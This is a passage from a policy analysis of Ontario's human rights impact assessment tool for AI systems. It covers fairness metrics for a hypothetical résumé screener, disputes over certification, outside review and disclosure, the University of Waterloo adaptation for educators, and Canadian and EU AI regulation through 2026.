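The commissions warn that metrics testing does not replace an analysis under human rights law. In the example, a woman who complains could point to the 12-point gap and the career-gap penalty as evidence that her sex was a factor in her rejection. Equal odds would not rebut that evidence, though they might later help the retailer show that the software selects for qualifications. The retailer would still have to show that it could not use a less harmful method without undue hardship.

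A system can discriminate even if it selects people from different groups at equal rates, because discrimination against some members of a group can be discrimination against the group. The commissions give the example of pregnant women. Similarly, a screener could select half of the men and half of the women while rejecting nearly every mother with a career gap.

In *Fraser v. Canada* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a pension rule that denied credits to people in a job-sharing programme, most of whom were mothers of young children. A lower court had attributed their losses to a personal choice to share jobs. The Supreme Court ruled for the women, six to three, because the rule affected women disproportionately, according to the Human Rights Legal Support Centre's *Supreme Court of Canada clarifies the law on adverse effect discrimination*. *Fraser* was a Charter case and the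 retailer is subject to the Code, but the ruling is a warning to any employer that plans to defend a career-gap penalty by saying that women choose to take time off.

There is a reasonable case for equal odds. It takes account of who is qualified, so, as *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) notes, it does not penalize a system for a legitimate link between group membership and the outcome. This case depends on whether the link is legitimate, and therefore on where the label "qualified" comes from.

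The retailer's labels would probably come from performance reviews. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes almost the same system, in which a company predicts review scores from résumés and then checks the software's fairness against those scores. The paper points out that reviews are often discriminatory, so the software can pass a fairness test that has inherited the reviewers' bias. Suppose 20 qualified women were labelled "unqualified" because of reviewers' prejudice, and the screener rejected all 20. There would really be 80 qualified women, of whom the screener selected 48. Their real chance of selection would be 60%, not 80%, and the screener would fail the equal odds test.

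The retailer also has no reviews for people it never hired, so its labels may not be reliable for ordinary applicants. Fawkes and colleagues looked for three problems in 14 standard datasets: biased labels, missing outcomes, and outcomes influenced by an organization's other policies. Every dataset had at least one, and about 60% had all three. The researchers found that demographic parity, which compares selection rates between groups, was the most robust to these problems and predictive-value measures were the most fragile. So the retailer should always report selection rates, because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of who is qualified.

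*Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) describes a distinction, from Wachter and colleagues, between metrics that preserve existing social bias and those that do not take it as a neutral starting point. Metrics that compare selection rates are in the second group. Wachter and colleagues prefer this group where the law seeks substantive equality, which means more than identical treatment. Canadian law also seeks substantive equality, but that doesn't mean a Canadian tribunal would require equal selection rates.

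### What a finished assessment gives an organization

An organization that completes both parts has a written record and a category, but not a score, a certificate or legal advice. The commissions state that the assessment gives no definitive answer on whether a system breaks the law, and that nobody can escape liability by claiming to have complied with or relied on it. A vendor's completed assessment won't protect its customers either. DLA Piper warns that employers cannot use a contract to disclaim responsibility for discrimination caused by their AI tools.

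A dated record of the options a company tested can still be useful, because it is the kind of evidence that the school district in *Moore* lacked. The same record could also help a complainant, for example if the retailer wrote down the 12-point gap in March and was still using the screener unchanged in December. Refusing to look for such a gap is still no defence. DLA Piper advises organizations to settle questions of confidentiality and legal privilege (the rule that protects communications with lawyers) before they start an assessment.

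It is less clear how much weight the Human Rights Tribunal would give the questionnaire. DLA Piper notes that the Tribunal must consider the OHRC's policies if a party asks it to, but does not say that the questionnaire counts as a policy.

### The dispute over certification

Many of the private companies the LCO consulted wanted a certificate or licence. They said the assessment would have much more effect if they could publicize the result or rely on it when someone challenged their system. Human rights experts and academics advised against this. They argued that no one could approve an AI system in advance, because the law depends too much on the facts of each case and AI systems are too unpredictable. They also feared that a certificate would excuse companies when something went wrong.

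The LCO sided with the experts. Lindsay and Thomas acknowledge that certification would encourage use, but they argue that an assessment done beforehand cannot absolve an organization of responsibility for what its system later does. Human rights enforcement in Ontario is based on what happened. Lindsay and Thomas call the six categories a "reasonable, practical compromise".

That is a convincing answer to companies that want protection in court. It is less complete for those that want something to show customers, since a certificate could state that an outsider had checked the answers on a given date without binding a tribunal. But customers might read more into it. Nonnecke and Dawson (2022), in *Human rights impact assessments for AI*, warn that certification marks can create "false trust", as they have in other industries. A mark showing that the retailer's screener passed equal odds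 would be accurate, but few applicants would guess that it could pass with a 12-point gap. The categories carry some of the same risk, because nothing stops a company from advertising that its system is in category I.

### The dispute over outside review

The questionnaire is a self-assessment. Question 28 is whether an independent third party did the audit, but an organization can answer "no" and continue. During the consultations, people asked the LCO whether the lack of outside review would lead to "ethics washing", where a company advertises its ethics without changing its conduct. Others wondered whether outside review was unnecessary, given that organizations remain legally responsible for their systems.

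Lindsay and Thomas accept self-assessment only for low-risk systems. For high-risk ones, they want an outsider to evaluate the system or at least review the assessment. They are wary of leaving this to the growing private verification industry, whose firms may lack independence or be too lenient, and they conclude that high-risk systems need some form of government oversight. The LCO therefore wants considerably more than its own questionnaire provides. This gap is understandable in a voluntary document, but users could easily miss it.

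Legal responsibility is a weak substitute for review, because a rejected applicant may never find out that the software treated her differently. But under the LCO's proposal, if only high-risk systems need outside review and organizations classify their own systems, some will have a reason to choose the lower label. Nonnecke and Dawson warn that developers might play down risks to avoid oversight. An employer that tracks keystrokes could play down the risk by answering "no" to question 5 in Part A. A reviewer would need to check at least a sample of the systems that organizations had classed as low risk.

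### The dispute over disclosure

Most people in the consultations accepted that organizations should disclose something, but they disagreed about how much. Some doubted that organizations would reveal problems unless the law made them, and asked how anyone could address problems that stayed hidden. Many companies worried that some organizations might skip the assessment if they had to publish every risk they found, including those they had already dealt with. Lindsay and Thomas report the fear that compulsory disclosure would create this "perverse incentive".

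The LCO says governments and public agencies should be legally required to post at least a summary of the full assessment on a public register. Lindsay and Thomas insist on a legal requirement because public bodies have sometimes failed to disclose AI systems even after promising to. They are more tentative about private companies, and suggest that disclosure could depend on the level of risk, as it does under the EU's AI Act.

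Canada's experience shows that requiring publication is not enough. The federal government requires its departments to publish the results of their algorithmic impact assessments, but Nonnecke and Dawson found in 2022 that departments had completed and published few of them. They point to weak enforcement and the difficulty of finding the necessary resources and expertise, so the low number doesn't prove that publication deters departments.

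An assessment kept secret can still improve a project, but residents have no way to check it. Sidewalk Labs, an affiliate of Google's parent company, planned a "smart city" district in Toronto, and a human rights assessment covered more than 50 of its proposed digital services. Nonnecke and Dawson credit the assessment with strengthening the project's human rights safeguards, but nobody released the final report, and the project was eventually abandoned.

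The companies' worry is strongest while the assessment is voluntary, since a firm that fears publication can skip it. If the law required an assessment, firms couldn't skip it, but they could still write vague answers. A short public summary would reduce the problem if it had to include specific facts, such as the category, the grounds tested and the selection rate for each group. The retailer could then keep its lawyers' advice private but would have to publish the figures of 50% and 38%.

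## How the tool has been received and used

The tool is voluntary and nobody has to publish the answers, so a company could use it for years without anyone outside knowing. Many organizations have announced or recommended the tool, but this does not show that anyone has filled it in or changed an AI system as a result.

### Announcements and recommendations

The legal press covered the tool and the Backgrounder. Burns (2025) reported the Backgrounder's release in *Ontario Law Commission releases paper on AI impact assessments and human rights*, for the news service Law360 Canada. Law Times' *Ontario Human Rights Commission 2024–25 annual report touches upon AI impact assessments* noted that the Ontario Human Rights Commission (OHRC) had presented the tool as part of its year's work. Outside the legal press, Future of Good's *Tool to help AI developers ascertain potential human rights infringements*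 highlighted the questions about who might be harmed and whether a problem needs AI. The OHRC's launch announcement also appeared on Settlement At Work, a website for people who help newcomers settle in Ontario.

Lawyers, charities and settlement workers have all had a chance to hear about the tool, mostly as its makers describe it. DLA Piper went further and advised employers on the legal risks of completing it. But the firm also repeated the backwards instruction at question 22, an error it would probably have noticed if it had tried the questions on a real system.

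The LCO expected organizations to absorb the tool into their own procedures. Many large organizations told the LCO that they already had "responsible AI" frameworks covering privacy and data security, and many participants wanted to add the new questions to those. Lindsay and Thomas were confident that this would happen over time. If it does, outsiders will find it hard to see, because the questions will appear in a company's internal forms, possibly without the tool's name.

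Some people may also learn from the tool without completing it. The LCO found widespread inexperience with human rights law in its consultations, and Lindsay and Thomas hoped that an assessment could teach people who had no training in it. For example, a developer might read the section on proxies and drop postal codes from a model without finishing an assessment.

### The University of Waterloo's version for educators

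Long (2025), in *AI Human Rights Impact Assessment for Educators*, thoroughly reworked the tool for the University of Waterloo, in Ontario. Long considered the original needed and valuable but thought it would be difficult to apply in education, which supports the complaint from the consultations that the tool was too general. Long doesn't identify the parts that caused the difficulty, but the changes give a good indication of which they were.

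| | The 2024 tool | The Waterloo guide |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 59 questions | 27 questions |
| Purpose | Objectives, people affected and alternatives | The same, plus learning outcomes |
| High risk | Depends on a combination of answers | "Yes" to any one of five questions |
| Unequal results | Compares groups; looks for proxies and missing data | Educators plan how to check for biased output |
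| Lawful exceptions | Three questions | None |
| Result | One of six categories | A warning of possible high risk |
| Reducing the risk | 33 questions | 10 questions on bias, expert advice, transparency and audits |

Two of Long's five high-risk questions are new. They cover AI that presents itself as a teacher, expert or mentor, and AI that impersonates a real person. Long is concerned that students may trust such a system too much and stop thinking for themselves. The guide's list of possible harms also includes loss of privacy and the sharing of students' original work. A chatbot tutor could harm every student equally in these ways, so the guide addresses some of what critics wanted the original to cover beyond discrimination.

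The rule that one "yes" is enough also avoids a weakness in the original. Under the 2024 rules, a system that monitors people's behaviour but does not influence a decision counts as "low stakes". Long treats software as potentially high risk if it analyses students' faces, voices or movements to draw conclusions about them, even if those conclusions do not affect a grade.

The guide's biggest cut is everything between finding unequal results and deciding whether they are lawful. It omits questions 20–22, so the faulty instructions for those questions can't mislead educators, but it also doesn't help them decide whether a difference between groups is justified.

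The missing questions matter little for a single class. One of Long's examples is exam-monitoring software that flags "suspicious" movements and so picks out students with tics. An instructor with 40 students might have only one who is affected, so comparing percentages would reveal very little. Long's suggestion to try the software on simulated cases and collect feedback from a range of students is more practical. A university buying the same software for 40,000 students could and should compare how often it flags students with and without disabilities. The missing questions matter for such institutional decisions, and Long offers the guide for these too, with a scenario about a discussion-moderation tool that a university might adopt more widely.

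The guide also contains legal mistakes. It correctly describes the three-part test for discrimination but attributes it to *R. v. Jordan*, a 2016 Supreme Court of Canada decision about delays in criminal trials, instead of *Moore*. Two of its examples list socioeconomic status as a protected characteristic, but it isn't one under the Code, and the guide's own glossary leaves it out of the Code's grounds. Long consulted a librarian, a professor of management sciences, and an ethicist who also tests software, but the acknowledgements don't mention a lawyer. The tool's makers recommend including a lawyer on an assessment team, and anyone adapting the tool for another sector should include one too.

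Long's guide is good evidence that someone outside the two commissions found the tool worth rewriting, but much weaker evidence that anyone has used it. The guide fills in answers only for a warm-up example about an app for ordering pizza. Its ten scenarios describe people about to complete the questionnaire, such as a librarian planning to demonstrate Microsoft Copilot, but don't include their answers.

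### Should an assessment be compulsory?

The doubt about whether anyone uses the tool goes back to a dispute in the consultations, where many participants told the LCO that the assessment had to be compulsory to be effective. They expected organizations with no legal obligation to skip it or rush through it, and they saw a risk of "ethics washing".

Because the tool is voluntary, the hypothetical retailer could easily assess its freezer-maintenance software, announce that it had completed a human rights assessment, and never assess the résumé screener. A law requiring assessments would prevent this if it specified which systems an organization had to assess.

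Other participants, especially those representing private companies, preferred to let organizations adopt and adapt the tool voluntarily. They worried that detailed requirements would deter innovation or make no sense in some settings, and they pointed out that guidelines are easier to update than statutes as technology changes. They also wondered how rigid requirements would fit into existing compliance procedures. Many private-sector participants feared that another assessment would overburden them or conflict with those they already had to do.

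The LCO wants federal and provincial legislation to require public and private organizations to carry out a human rights assessment, with standards, policies and directives supplying the details. A requirement in regulations would be its second choice. Lindsay and Thomas would be wary of putting the details of any questionnaire, including their own, into law.

Their caution looks wise given the mistakes in Part A. If a statute had copied the faulty instruction for question 22, correcting it would have required an amendment. If the statute set out a general duty and left the questionnaire separate, the makers could fix the wording themselves.

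The proposal is less persuasive as a remedy for ethics washing. Lindsay and Thomas argue that a binding duty would "strongly mitigate" the risk, but they also quote a warning that a superficial assessment can be "little more than a box-ticking exercise". Someone would have to check the answers to prevent that, so the LCO's case for making assessments mandatory depends heavily on its separate proposal for outside review of high-risk systems.

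Lindsay and Thomas respond to concerns about overlapping requirements by saying that they designed the tool to be consistent with existing and proposed Canadian AI legislation. This addresses the fear of contradictory rules but not the extra paperwork, since a company might still have to explain the same system on three different forms.

### What the law requires so far

Canada has not adopted the LCO's proposal. The closest attempt at the federal level was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), a 2022 bill that would have required developers of "high-impact" systems to identify, assess and reduce possible bias and harm before anyone used them. The bill lapsed in January 2025 when the government prorogued Parliament, which ended all unfinished government bills. According to Lindsay and Thomas, even if AIDA had passed, it would not have covered most government services or some areas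 with continuing discrimination, such as education.

In June 2026 the federal government released a national AI strategy. As a strategy, it does not oblige companies to test anything. The Canadian Human Rights Commission, which contributed to the tool, responded within days in its *Statement* (2026). It urged the government to involve diverse communities in developing AI and to advance accessibility and gender equality as it carried out the strategy (So, 2026, *Canadian Human Rights Commission urges government to engage diverse communities*). The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Canada still has no meaningful AI regulation* accuses the government of rushing into a strategy, favouring business interests and ignoring well-documented harms.

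Ontario has gone further, but only for the public sector. Its *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* has four sections on AI, two of which are powers to make regulations. It provides for certain public bodies to develop an "accountability framework" for their AI systems, and for disclosure, reporting and prohibitions on some uses. It doesn't mention human rights. Lindsay and Thomas think public bodies could use the tool to meet part of these requirements. That is plausible, but a body could also write a framework that covers security and reliability and leaves out discrimination.

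The Act came into force in January 2025, according to the OECD's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI policies. Public bodies did not then have a complete set of AI rules to follow, because the Act leaves the details to regulations. In September 2026 the OECD still described the Act's expected benefits as depending on whether "regulations are approved".

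The Act also makes exceptions for AI used by courts, tribunals and the criminal justice system, including the police. Lindsay and Thomas object that this could leave some of the riskiest systems, such as face recognition and predictive policing, effectively unregulated. The Charter and the Code still apply, and the Toronto police services board has had its own AI policy since 2022, which fills part of the gap there. But a person misidentified by face recognition in another city would have to rely mainly on general law, after the harm had happened.

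Ontario's Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive, which dates from 1 December 2024, sets rules for the provincial government's own use of AI. Officials must explain how they will use a system, identify and assess its risks, plan how to control them, and monitor and report on the results. The directive does not explicitly require an impact assessment, so a ministry could use the tool for part of this work or choose another method.

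None of this reaches the retailer, which still has no legal duty to assess the screener before using it.

### Two compulsory assessments elsewhere

The federal government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment shows how the LCO's preferred arrangement works in practice. A Treasury Board directive makes the assessment compulsory for federal departments that automate administrative decisions, and a separate questionnaire contains the details. The directive took effect in April 2019, and departments had to comply from April 2020. By February 2025 officials were on their fourth review of the directive and the questionnaire, so the arrangement allows frequent revision, as its supporters hoped.

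The federal assessment is mandatory, but its questionnaire dealt so briefly with bias in early 2025 that a department could complete it and learn little about discrimination. The Ontario tool has detailed questions about discrimination, which no one is required to answer. Lindsay and Thomas suggest incorporating all or part of it into the federal assessment, which would give federal officials much better questions without requiring a new statute.

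The European Union also keeps the duty to assess separate from the questionnaire used to do it. Article 27 of its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires some organizations to assess how a high-risk system would affect fundamental rights before they use it. These are public bodies, private providers of public services, and organizations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary retailer would not have to assess a résumé screener in this way, although the Act classes hiring software as high risk and imposes other duties on those who make and use it. The EU assessment duty therefore covers fewer organizations than the LCO's proposal, which applies to private organizations generally.

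White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the EU has also delayed its requirements for high-risk AI systems, through an amendment in force since 27 July 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). As of December 2026, the European assessment is not yet required, so Canadian governments can't yet learn from how organizations comply with it.

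### How official bodies have built on the tool

Official work on AI and human rights since 2024 has not always involved the tool. In January 2026, the Ontario Human Rights Commission and Ontario's privacy commissioner issued joint principles for the responsible use of AI, mainly for public bodies. The Commission's announcement, *Privacy and Human Rights Commissions release joint principles for responsible use* (2026), mentions the provincial directive as one of the frameworks behind the principles, but not the tool. The principles and the tool could work well together, since the principles describe what a good system should be like and the tool contains questions for checking part of that.

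The Senate of Canada's human rights committee studied AI between February and May 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the committee warns that AI's harms may outweigh its benefits unless people apply "a human rights lens" to its development and use. Its concerns include surveillance at work, algorithmic discrimination and the lack of meaningful accountability. The tool's makers had similar concerns, but that does not mean the committee endorses their questionnaire.

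The LCO has since turned to criminal justice, the sector that Ontario's Act leaves out. Its final report, *AI in Criminal Justice* (Law Commission of Ontario, 2026), appeared in October with recommendations. A Law Times headline described the LCO as pitching "laws, frameworks" for AI in criminal justice, which is consistent with its view that an impact assessment is only one part of a larger system of legislation, audits, oversight and remedies. The LCO also listed the tool among its main AI work in a submission to the federal government on the national strategy (Law Commission of Ontario, 2025).

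The OHRC's most direct recent recommendation of the tool came in autumn 2026, in a warning about surveillance pricing, the use of AI and personal data to charge people different prices for the same product. Dino (2026), in *Ontario Human Rights Commission warns surveillance pricing could violate Human Rights Code*, reports that the OHRC urged businesses considering such technology to consult the tool and the January principles. It did not require them to complete an assessment. The warning's hypothetical examples included a woman who pays more than men for a late-night ride, a person with a mobility disability who pays more for food delivery, and an Asian customer who pays more for decorations before Lunar New Year.

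The tool suits software that sets a price for each customer fairly well. Such software makes a decision, and if it tracks purchasing habits to do so, the answers to questions 5 and 8 are "yes" and the system is high risk. Question 16 would lead the seller to check whether shopping patterns act as proxies for race or disability. Many sellers won't know their customers' race or disability status, so they can't compare the prices that different groups pay, and their software would probably fall into category IV.

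If a seller has the data and finds a gap it can't justify, it should ignore the published instruction at question 22, because that instruction contradicts the OHRC's warning.
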